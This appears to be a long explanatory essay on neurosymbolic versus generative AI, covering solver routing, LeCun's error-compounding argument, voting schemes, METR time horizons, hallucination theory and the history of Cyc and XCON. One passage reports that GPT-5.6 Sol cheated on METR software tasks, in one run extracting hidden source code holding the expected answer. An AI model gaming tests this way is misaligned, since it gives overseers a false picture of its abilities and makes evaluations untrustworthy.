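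The benchmark is harder for translate-and-solve systems than some real applications would be. The model had to retranslate a statute of about 6,100 tokens for every tax case. A company could instead translate its rules once and have an expert check them, as Tunstall-Pedoe recommends for insurance policies. The software would still have to translate the facts of each case, and that step caused the most errors in the questions about tax owed. Dou and colleagues also selected these questions for their difficulty and tested models from 2025, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

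### Choosing a solver before the model runs

A system can avoid some of these errors by sending only suitable questions to a solver. In *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen (2026) built a router for a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a credit card. The router sends arithmetic, algebra and formal logic to three symbolic solvers, and word problems to a language model with 3.8 billion parameters.

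The router first reduces each question to a sequence of word types. "Calculate 4 + 3" becomes command, number, operator, number. A simple pattern recogniser, learned from labelled data and the language model's judgements, then assigns the sequence to a category. This takes less than 0.05 milliseconds and doesn't require running the language model.

On 100 new questions, the system answered 98.3% correctly when the model could write up to 512 tokens on word problems. The best alternative, in which the model wrote Python programs, scored 72.0%. An agent that had the same solvers but let the language model decide when to use them scored 58.7%. Sadhu and colleagues' main comparison with the agent uses a faster version of the system, limited to 30 tokens, which scored 78.0%.

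Three-quarters of the questions went to the solvers, and the reported scores imply that the slower version got all of these right, earning 75 points. If the faster version also got them all right, it solved only about 12% of the word problems, compared with 93.3% for the slower one. The slower version's 20-point lead would then come entirely from letting the language model generate more text.

The questions were also easy to sort because they came from three existing test sets with distinctive styles. An earlier version of the router, which used hand-written patterns, had also sorted them perfectly. *SymbolLKG* (2026) reports a harder test, in which its router chose the intended solver for 86.0% of 500 questions from five sets of logic problems. It scored between 85% and 100% on four of the sets, but only 53% on the fifth.

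### Who gets the credit

Many language models can now write a short program, run it and use the result in their answer. In a 2025 essay, Marcus argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI" by relying on symbolic tools such as code interpreters. Belle and Marcus add that developers don't always acknowledge this help, and that this leads people to overestimate how well language models reason on their own. A defender of generation can reply that the model generated the program and the interpreter only executed it, much as a calculator does arithmetic for an engineer.

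Part of this dispute is about definitions. In a footnote, Belle and Marcus leave open whether adding a Python interpreter counts as neurosymbolic in the same way as adding a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true. If running any program counts, nearly every AI product is neurosymbolic, because ordinary software already handles its input and output, and the claim that neurosymbolic AI has succeeded is true but uninformative. A definition limited to logical inference would exclude many of Marcus's examples.

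An experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 points on Olympiad problems in 2025, enough for a gold medal, without using code or any other external tool, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. OpenAI ran the test itself, and three former Olympiad winners graded the proofs. Nearly all the math results OpenAI released in October 2026 came from one AI agent answering one prompt, according to Scientific American, as cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

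These cases are good evidence that a model can find difficult proofs without using a checker during the search. They don't rule out that checkers were used in training, where a developer could reward a model for every proof that Lean accepts. Marcus asked OpenAI how it had built and trained the Olympiad model, but the company did not reveal the details.

A more useful test is to remove the symbolic part of a system and see what it can still do. On the Raspberry Pi, the best result for a small language model by itself was 37%, so the solvers clearly account for much of the performance. OpenAI's Olympiad model had no solver to remove. For the ten results of August 2026, removing Lean would leave all the arguments unchanged but remove a strong reason to believe them.

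### Objections from Sutton and LeCun

Sutton's view that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is probably a mistake applies most strongly to systems like the router. Its developers supplied a separate solver for each kind of structured question, and larger models may make such solvers unnecessary. Mellgren and colleagues cite earlier work in which writing Prolog raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 57.1% to 80.4%, but GPT-4's only from 92.0% to 95.2%. Their own 3-billion-parameter model, using Prolog, scored 80.21% on a standard test of word problems, while a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family had scored 91.6%. Even so, a larger model would not fit every device, and a solver needs very little computation.

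The objection is weaker against a proof checker. Lean contains no expert advice about how to find a proof, so it doesn't restrict the search the way built-in chess strategy did. It can also check as many attempts as the available computing power allows, without human help, so it is well suited to the large-scale search and learning that Sutton recommends.

In his 2022 position paper, LeCun considers symbolic logic difficult to reconcile with the way neural networks learn. They learn by gradients, which indicate how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The factoring example illustrates the difficulty, because when the checker rejects 89 and 91, it doesn't indicate whether 88 and 91 would be closer.

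Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the reward does not have to change smoothly. The model tries several answers, and training makes the ones the checker accepts more likely. This can be slow if almost every attempt fails. Other systems, such as DeepProbLog, replace true and false with probabilities, so a small change in the network produces a small change in the result. Belle and Marcus acknowledge that a network trained with logical constraints may still break them after training, so developers who need a guarantee also have to check its outputs during use.

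LeCun's broader complaint, that models learn too little about the physical world from text, also applies to many hybrids. A checker can enforce "keep the cup upright" only if it receives a measurement of the cup's tilt. Belle and Marcus agree that reliable answers about objects require a world model, but they expect neurosymbolic methods to provide one, whereas LeCun wants the system to learn it from observation. The two positions are closer than they seem, because LeCun's design includes hand-written cost functions that training cannot change. A developer could have a JEPA model predict the result of each action and a symbolic program check that prediction, provided that another component could reliably translate the model's predicted embedding into facts.

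## Whether errors are built into generation

A language model builds each answer on the tokens it has already written, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. LeCun turned this worry into a mathematical argument in 2023, in posts that the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. He pictures the correct answers to a question as a tree in which each branch is a different way to continue. Let e be the probability that a token leaves the tree. If e is the same for every token, errors are independent, and no later token can repair one, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

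P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens only 0.004% of the time. LeCun accepts that training can make e smaller, but he thinks the problem will remain as long as models generate answers token by token. In September 2025 he still said at a New York University seminar that such models "are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

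The algebra is correct, and Miranda (2026) accepts it in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. But the formula sets no practical limit until someone measures e. A model could write 10,000 tokens correctly 90% of the time if e were about 1 in 95,000. The argument therefore depends on how low e can go and whether its assumptions hold.

### Dropping the assumptions

Suppose a program runs each step three times and keeps the answer that at least two attempts agree on. The step can fail only if two or more attempts are wrong, which has a probability of

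3e²(1 − e) + e³

When e is 1%, this is about 0.03%, and the chance of getting through 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to about 74%. The amount of computation triples.

Voting works this well only if the attempts fail independently. If one error in ten were common to all three attempts, the chance of completing 1,000 steps would fall from 74% to about 29%, and extra votes could not remove the shared errors. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

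Errors within a single answer also depend on each other. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) gives the example of a model that misreads a constraint early on, so that everything that relies on it fails together. The formula can therefore underestimate how many answers are correct. If 1% of answers were wrong at every step and the other 99% were perfect, the average error rate per step would be 1%, but 99% of 100-step answers would be correct, not the 37% the formula gives.

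Nor is e the same for every token. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes separate error rates for a few key tokens and for all the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If a 1,000-token answer contains 20 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and the other tokens are never wrong, the whole answer is correct about 82% of the time. This helps explain why models can write several coherent pages. Having few key tokens slows the decline in accuracy as answers get longer but does not stop it, because longer tasks usually involve more key decisions.

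The assumption that errors are beyond repair is the easiest to challenge. In the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one participant points out that a model can write down a wrong answer in its chain of thought, then revise it. To see how much this matters, suppose a model goes wrong with probability e at each step and, once wrong, gets back on track with probability r at each later step. Over a long run, the chance that it is on track settles at

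r / (e + r)

If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step and a 20% chance of repairing an existing one, its chance of being correct levels off at about 95%, however long the answer. Some errors can't be repaired, because the model may fail to notice its mistake or may have already acted on it, for example by sending an email.

One mistake can also make later mistakes more likely. A model trains mostly on text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text, errors included. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) calls this mismatch exposure bias. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found that two models predicted the last digit of an answer more accurately when they were given the correct earlier digits. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a formula in which the error rate at each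 step rises by a fixed fraction of the error rate at every earlier step. If that fraction were 2%, an error rate of 1% at the first step would grow to about 7% by the hundredth. The formula is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) suggests that a model corrects its errors until a problem reaches a certain complexity, after which accuracy falls quickly. The paper's assumptions fitted several tests but failed on at least one, which involved addition.

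### The same arithmetic for default rules

Symbolic systems have a version of LeCun's problem. If a chain of reasoning uses 100 default rules, each of which holds 99% of the time, and their exceptions are independent, all 100 hold together only about 37% of the time. Cyc's arguments are often that long, and Lenat and Marcus accept that such chains can go wrong.

The 37% figure is the chance that every rule holds, but the conclusion may be true even when one fails. A parent estranged from a daughter might still smile for some other reason. Exceptions also tend to occur together, since one estrangement could make several rules about families fail at once.

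Running the engine again does not help, because a deterministic engine with the same rules will make the same mistake every time. The system needs new information, such as a record of the estrangement or a more specific rule. But a person can check all 100 premises for the weak one. The decay disappears when the premises are strictly true, as in arithmetic, because sound inference adds no errors. So symbolic systems have a large advantage over generation in mathematics but a much smaller one in common-sense reasoning.

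### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether voting could keep errors from compounding in practice. The test used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Apple researchers had found that language models' accuracy on this puzzle collapses as the number of disks grows. A stack of D disks takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575.

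The researchers made a separate call to the language model for every move. For each one, a program collected answers until one of them was k votes ahead of every other. If a single attempt is right with probability p, and all the wrong attempts agree with each other, which is the worst case, the chance of completing s steps is

P(all correct) = [1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

With p at 99%, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing all the moves, and a lead of four gives about 99%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead.

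Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that got about one move in a thousand wrong, and required a lead of three. The program also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these often came from confused reasoning. The system made every move correctly.

The researchers supplied a good deal by hand. They divided the task into single moves, decided what information each call needed, and gave the model this strategy:

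- If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- Otherwise, make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk.

The model therefore applied a rule a million times without having to plan. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that models most often suggest the same strategy when they aren't given one. They also accept that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle. In preliminary work on multiplication, the model itself split up the problems. With enough votes, the system solved all the test problems with five-digit numbers and met the 95% target on those with six-digit numbers.

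The errors were not fully independent, even in such a uniform task. In the worst case, move 10,241, the system needed 18 votes because some attempts mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. The right answer won, but if the mistake had been more common than the right answer, voting would have failed, and adding votes would have made the wrong result more certain.

The study is a clear counterexample to the claim that a long generated process must go wrong. It does not show how many real tasks people or models can divide into small steps that each have one recognisable right answer.

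### How long a task can models complete?

METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, measures reliability on less repetitive work. It times human experts on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs AI systems on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the AI's success to human completion time. A model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The AI may finish the same tasks much faster.

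*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR figures that put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% reliability but only 25 minutes for 80%. If the chance of failure per minute of task length were constant, as in LeCun's formula, the 80% horizon would be about 44 minutes. GPT-5 therefore failed on short tasks more often than a constant rate implies. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks. A constant rate would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about two minutes.

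Stronger evidence against independent errors comes from repeated runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs a model six times on each task. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks, instead of about two-thirds. GPT-5's failures seem to depend much more on the task than on random slips.

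LeCun could reply that e differs from task to task. The formula could then still hold, but length alone would be a poor predictor of whether a model will succeed. The finding also weakens the case for voting, because repeated attempts don't help with tasks that a model always fails.

Time horizons have grown from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (Timothy Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, as the repair model would predict.

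The latest horizon estimates are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was anywhere from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated. METR (2026) found that in one such run the model had extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

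METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. He adds that models still fall short of people on work that requires judgement.

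METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score the results. Models do worse on messier work, so a one-week horizon does not mean a model can replace an employee for a week.

### Why models make up facts

Researchers call a model's plausible but false statements hallucinations. When asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Errors compounding from token to token can't explain these mistakes, since a birthday takes only a few tokens.

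Kalai and Santosh Vempala offered a statistical explanation for hallucination in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). The explanation covers base models, which are trained only to imitate a body of text. The main idea is that generating true statements is at least as hard as telling them from false ones.

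Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are false ones picked at random. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. If m is the share of the test that it gets wrong, then the rate at which it generates falsehoods satisfies

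error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, the difference between how much of the training text and how much of the model's output lies above the threshold.

To prove this, suppose the model accepts a fraction a of the false statements. Each accepted statement has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least a fraction a of the model's output. Suppose the model also rejects a fraction b of the true text. If it is calibrated, about the same fraction of its output lies below the threshold. True statements can make up at most |V|/|E| of the output there, so the rest is false. The total false output is therefore at least a + b minus the corrections, and a + b equals 2m.

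A birthday has 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. A calibrated model that gets 10% of the test wrong must therefore generate false birthdays almost 20% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues also link the error rate to how often facts appear in training. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This follows Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 of the 100 butterflies in a net are the only ones of their species, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is roughly 20%. The exact bound subtracts a term that shrinks as the training set grows. In the birthday example, a perfectly calibrated model would have an error rate of at least about 8% with a million training examples and 18% with 100 million.

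These results rest on several assumptions:

- The facts are arbitrary, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from another's.
- The model is well calibrated, which training on text tends to produce.
- There are many more plausible false answers than true ones.
- The training text contains no errors. This favours the model, since real text contains plenty.

*Innovation* (2026) adds that without a further assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts, one version of the 2023 bound guarantees nothing once the training set is large enough.

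The proof would apply equally to a model that produced whole sentences at once instead of one token at a time, so LeCun's remedy would not remove this source of error by itself.

### What changes if a model can abstain

Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. As an exception, they describe a simple program that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Their lower bound on errors does not apply to this program because it is not built to match the distribution of its training text. The program is also a small symbolic system, and it is accurate because it answers only the few questions it covers.

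A language model can escape part of the bound in the same way if further training makes it abstain when its confidence is low. This training doesn't supply the missing birthday, and the model still has to detect that the information is missing. Abstention is less useful for mistakes in reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in each of ten trials, although there is only one. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in a chain of thought, counts letters reliably.

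Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade models discourages abstention. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could only help. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points.

Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, while another gets 70 right and 1 wrong and declines the other 29. The first wins under ordinary grading, by 90 points to 70. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, the first scores 0 and the second scores 61. A doctor might well prefer the second model, even though it ranks lower on accuracy alone.

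### Measured error rates

Error rates vary so much between tasks that a single value of e tells a user very little.

| Task | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One Tower of Hanoi move, with a short response | GPT-4.1 mini | Wrong about once in 1,000 attempts |
| One Tower of Hanoi move, with a response of over 700 tokens | GPT-4.1 mini | Wrong about once in 10 attempts |
| Counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" | DeepSeek-V3 | Wrong in all 10 trials |
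| Software tasks of 90 minutes to three hours | GPT-5 | Failed every time on about a third of tasks |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-6 Astra | Failed on 2.4% of problems |

The first four rows describe models from 2025 or earlier, and the letter-counting trials were a demonstration rather than a representative sample. None of these figures measures how often models hallucinate in everyday use. That rate would depend heavily on what people ask, since large models rarely make mistakes about often-repeated facts such as Einstein's birthday.

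### A measurement that could settle the dispute

Miranda suggests checking whether a model with recoverable errors fits real systems better than (1 − e)ⁿ does. METR's data can't settle this, because tasks that take people longer are usually harder in other ways too. Researchers would need tasks they could lengthen without making the individual steps harder.

Researchers could first measure the error rate e on single steps, with every earlier step correct. They could then run the system on tasks of 100, 300 and 1,000 steps, recording each error and whether the system repaired it. If e is 1%, LeCun's formula predicts success rates of 37%, 5% and 0.004%. The repair model, with a repair rate r of 20%, predicts about 95% at all three lengths.

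A test should require the system to find its own steps, unlike the Tower of Hanoi study, and allow it to abstain. Long proofs would work well because Lean could check them. Researchers should also include tasks that depend on common sense, judged by human experts, and give the same tasks to a symbolic system that uses default rules. The comparison would show whether errors accumulate faster in generated text or in chains of rules that are usually true.

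## Whether enough knowledge can be written down

A symbolic system can reason without error and still fail because nobody has entered the knowledge that a question requires. Critics doubt that people can ever enter enough knowledge for a system to work outside narrow fields. There may be too many facts, people may be unable to state much of what they know, and some information, such as a camera image, does not arrive as statements.

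### Why Lenat began writing rules by hand

Lenat became famous for the Automated Mathematician (AM), a program that was supposed to make discoveries on its own. AM, his 1976 doctoral project, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding interesting ideas. According to Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of Lenat's work, AM kept a list of possible tasks, scored each by how promising it looked, and always worked on the one with the highest score. One heuristic was to try a more general version of any concept that turned out to have very few examples.

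Lenat's program AM reportedly rediscovered the natural numbers, the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lenat had to inspect the results and name the concepts. Ritchie and Hanna argued in 1984 that his description was unclear about what had produced the discoveries, and he never published the code.

Then AM ran out of ideas. Lenat estimated that each discovery drew on about 24 heuristics, and that each heuristic contributed to about 24 discoveries. If there are D discoveries and H heuristics, counting the uses of heuristics in both ways gives

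24 × D = 24 × H, so D = H

A program with a few hundred heuristics would therefore make a few hundred discoveries and stop. AM made more discoveries when Lenat added heuristics by hand, but the improvement never lasted. EURISKO, a successor that could invent its own heuristics, eventually stopped making discoveries too.

Lenat concluded that people avoid this because they can borrow ideas from everything else they know. A doctor might think of surrounding an infection as a general would surround an army. A program without common sense has nothing to borrow from, and Lenat did not expect it to pick up common sense by reading because, as he wrote in 1995, "learning occurs at the fringe of what one already knows". He therefore started Cyc in 1984, planning to enter about a million rules by hand, after which the system would know enough to learn from text.

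This argument has two parts, and it is possible to accept only one of them. Stephen Wolfram, who developed Wolfram Alpha, agrees wholeheartedly that AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge of the world, but in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) he treats how to encode it as a separate question.

### A horse, a barn and a wet head

Cyc's developers looked for missing knowledge by reading random pieces of text and asking what the writer had expected the reader to know. Lenat and Marcus give the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". Readers take "its" to refer to the horse, but if "roof" replaces "head", they take it to refer to the barn. To make the same choices, a program needs to know that horses have heads, barns don't, and barns have roofs.

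An ontologist, the person who writes the entries, then tries to make each rule as general as possible. "Horses have heads" becomes "animals have heads". The ontologist also adds other things that everyone knows about heads:

- A horse has only one head.
- Two horses don't share a head.
- A horse keeps the same head all its life.
- The head joins the body at the top of the neck and faces forward.
- The head is about a tenth of the size of the body.

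These are all default rules, with exceptions such as Cerberus and the occasional two-headed calf.

General rules stop the collection from growing out of control. The rule about the Linnaean classification, which saved Cyc's developers from entering facts such as "no moose is a mouse", looks like this in logic, where a taxon is any group in the classification:

∀a ∀b ((Taxon(a) ∧ Taxon(b) ∧ ¬Subgroup(a, b) ∧ ¬Subgroup(b, a)) → Disjoint(a, b))

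In Cyc, one general rule replaces a hundred million facts about living things once someone has recorded which group each of 10,000 kinds belongs to, which takes about 10,000 links. Cyc treats occupations similarly. One general rule and a thousand links such as "surgeons are doctors" replace about a million rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons". Lenat therefore calls the exact number of assertions in Cyc a red herring.

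The saving can lead to false conclusions, because the engine assumes that two groups have no members in common unless a link between them is recorded. If nobody records that spaniels are dogs, it will conclude that no spaniel is a dog. Biological classification is also an unusually favourable example, because biologists had worked on it for more than two centuries before Cyc's developers used it, and nobody had done the same for heads and barns.

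Ontologists can also easily generalize too far. Cyc has a tool that helps them turn "different horses don't share a leg" into "different physical objects don't share physical parts", but two semi-detached houses share a wall. Even sensible rules can combine badly. Liu describes a researcher's system that represented "X fell" as "gravity carried X downward". The system also had a rule that anyone who falls into a river drowns if they can't swim and have no friends to rescue them. Since gravity has no arms, legs or friends, the system concluded that gravity had drowned.

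### What Cyc cost and what it achieved

In the late 1980s, Cyc's developers estimated how much a system would have to know to have common sense. The computer scientist Alan Kay multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 concepts each and got 900,000. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, got 800,000 by assuming that people learn four concepts in each of their 200,000 waking hours before the age of 21. The developers settled on a million concepts. The agreement between these estimates is limited evidence that they are right, because they depend on guesses such as four concepts an hour.

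Lenat's forecasts of when Cyc would be able to learn by itself kept moving, as Liu documents.

| Date | Forecast or claim |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Cyc will know enough by 1995 to start learning from text |
| 1995 | Cyc will learn by reading and by making discoveries within about ten years |
| 2001 | Cyc will have 100 million assertions by 2007, as many as a typical person knows, and by 2011 will have learned everything humanity knows |
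| 2015 | With 15 million assertions, Cyc has 95% of the knowledge it needs to start learning |

Cyc reached about 30 million assertions after 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million, according to the summary of Liu's history quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025). In 2023, Lenat and Marcus wrote that people still checked every rule by hand before it entered the knowledge base.

These totals work out at less than $7 and about eight minutes per assertion, if a person-year is 2,000 hours. But Lenat also estimated that a single rule took about 80 minutes, including eliciting and testing it. At that rate, 30 million assertions would have taken 20,000 person-years, so most must have been much quicker to write. Specific facts probably account for some of the difference. In a Cyc-based database of terrorist groups, an intelligence specialist with a little training could enter assertions such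 as the year a group was founded at a rate of up to 100 an hour.

Cycorp has been profitable, which is unusual for a company that began with an ambitious research project. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic as clients. Doctors at the Cleveland Clinic could type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). Liu concludes that all known commercial uses rely on standard methods for building expert systems, combining databases and retrieving information, and finds no evidence that common sense gave Cyc an advantage over ordinary business software.

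The best evidence on the other side is Lenat's own claim, in a 2019 presentation, that the Cleveland Clinic project required 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5% of the knowledge base. He also claimed that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the doctors' questions were already there. If he is right, general knowledge saved a great deal of work, but this does not show that a smaller medical system would have given worse answers.

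Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Cycorp has published no results on public benchmarks. In 2015, Ernest Davis and Marcus, both sympathetic to symbolic AI, complained that no systematic evaluation of Cyc had appeared and that outsiders could not tell how much of it dealt with common sense. A year later, Davis wrote that most AI researchers regarded it as an elaborate failure.

Lenat predicted that Cyc would start to learn by reading once it had enough hand-written knowledge, but after almost 40 years it had not. That counts against his plan, though not against every way of building a knowledge base. Defenders can reasonably say that Cyc is a single, secretive project, and that poor publicity does not imply poor performance. Ramanathan Guha, an early member of the team who later worked at Google, told Stanford Magazine that techniques rooted in Cyc have touched most people's lives.

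### XCON and the cost of upkeep

Knowledge also goes out of date. XCON, the expert system that configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation, shows how much work this can cause even in a narrow field. Its developer, McDermott, explains in *The Formative Years* that XCON added or replaced parts to complete a customer's order and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together.

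Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy, and that Digital had previously tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job. XCON is therefore good evidence that people can write down enough knowledge for a difficult practical task.

But the task kept changing. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 12 rules every working day. XCON still performed well, but it was becoming harder to change, so Digital designed a new rule language, RIME, and started writing a successor in it.

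Legal knowledge-based systems have a similar problem because parliaments amend and repeal laws at irregular intervals. Bench-Capon and Coenen argue in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems* (1992) that the burden of keeping up had limited their practical use. Common sense should be easier to maintain because facts such as horses having heads rarely change. Cyc's main difficulty was entering the knowledge in the first place, rather than keeping it current as with XCON.

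### Knowledge that people can't state

More staff would help with upkeep, but not with knowledge that nobody can put into words. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that everyday understanding rests on skills people acquire through their bodies and culture, and that these skills are not a collection of facts and rules. Most people can ride a bicycle but can't say how far to turn the handlebars when it starts to tip.

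In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart applied this argument to expert systems. A learner driver may follow a rule about what speed to change gear at, but an experienced driver changes gear by feel. If a programmer asks the experienced driver for rules, the driver may recall the ones that beginners use. A system built from those rules would perform like a competent beginner.

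Lenat thought AI researchers overrated the body, and according to Liu, he dismissed their interest in it as mystical worship. But Lenat and Marcus concede that what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener may be impossible to describe, even in English. They also argue that many applications need little physical skill.

The objection is strong for bicycles and can openers, and weaker for office work. XCON took over work from experienced staff and did it well using only rules. A rule can also exist even if people can't state it. Most English speakers can't explain why "a big red barn" sounds better than "a red big barn", but linguists have described the usual order of adjectives. Finding such rules takes research, however, and Cyc relied mainly on asking people what they knew.

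### Information that isn't in words

An engine can use the rule "if an animal's head is wet, dry it" only if its input includes the fact that the head is wet. A camera supplies millions of numbers for brightness and colour, none of them labelled "wet" or "head", and adding more rules about horses does not supply those labels.

In the 1990s Cyc could find a photograph of a rock climber when a user asked for "an adventurous man". It did this by searching captions that people had written. Given the caption, Cyc could work out that rock climbing is adventurous, but it could not have recognised the climber in the picture.

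Supporters of symbolic systems now mostly accept that a neural network has to do this part of the work. Using one removes the obstacle in practice, but it makes the engine depend on the network's output. If the network misclassifies a shiny coat as wet, the rules will lead to a wrong action.

### The frame problem

A description of a room can become false when someone moves something in it. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes pointed out how hard it is to state in logic everything that an action leaves unchanged, which they called the frame problem.

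Suppose a robot moves a cup from a table to a shelf. One rule states that the cup is now on the shelf. That rule does not imply that the lamp is still on or that the walls are still white, so the engine needs other rules for those. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 properties, it could need almost 100,000 rules about things that stay the same.

The logician Raymond Reiter published an elegant solution in 1991. It needs only one rule for each property, which lists every way in which the property can change:

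P holds after an action ↔ the action makes P true, or P held before and the action does not make it false

The lamp is on after an action if the action switched it on, or if it was already on and the action did not switch it off. With one rule like this for each property, the 1,000 properties need 1,000 rules instead of 100,000. But someone must still list everything that can put out a lamp, including a power cut or a fall.

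Cyc relies on defaults. Lenat and Marcus describe how a program given the fact that you own a house can infer that you probably owned it two years ago and will probably own it in three years. The inference becomes less certain as the interval grows, and an event such as a divorce can change the conclusion.

The difficult part is knowing which properties last. Liu cites an early case where Cyc concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after it had melted. Its developers had entered the fact that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but hadn't thought to add that a statue has to keep roughly its original shape. Logicians have a compact way to write down what stays the same, but people still have to supply the knowledge of causes. LeCun proposes that a world model learn this knowledge from video instead.

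### Everyday knowledge is inconsistent

People also hold beliefs that contradict each other, or that are true only for some purposes. A banana is a berry to a botanist but not to a shopper. This matters because in classical logic any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

Cyc's developers hired botanists partly to record what non-botanists believe about plants, including beliefs a botanist would reject. Cyc can keep expert and lay beliefs in separate contexts, and each context only has to be internally consistent. Lenat compares the contexts to the plates in a suit of armour, which are rigid individually but flexible together.

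Contexts answer the logical objection well, but they add work for the ontologist. When a new rule appears to contradict an old one, a tool alerts the ontologist, who has to decide which contexts each rule is true in. Liu cites a 2010 study of ResearchCyc, a version of Cyc for researchers, which found that even a trained ontologist could take several minutes to choose the right context for a piece of knowledge.

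A related objection is that there is no single correct way to divide the world into categories. A Japanese project that Lenat saw in 1986 began by separating things with souls from things without, and put large trees in the first group and small trees in the second. This didn't trouble Lenat, because the project only had to state twice that trees need water and sunlight. He concluded that a poor choice of categories makes a knowledge base longer but not wrong. That seems right as long as the developers remember to enter each shared fact in both categories.

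### Fields with written rules

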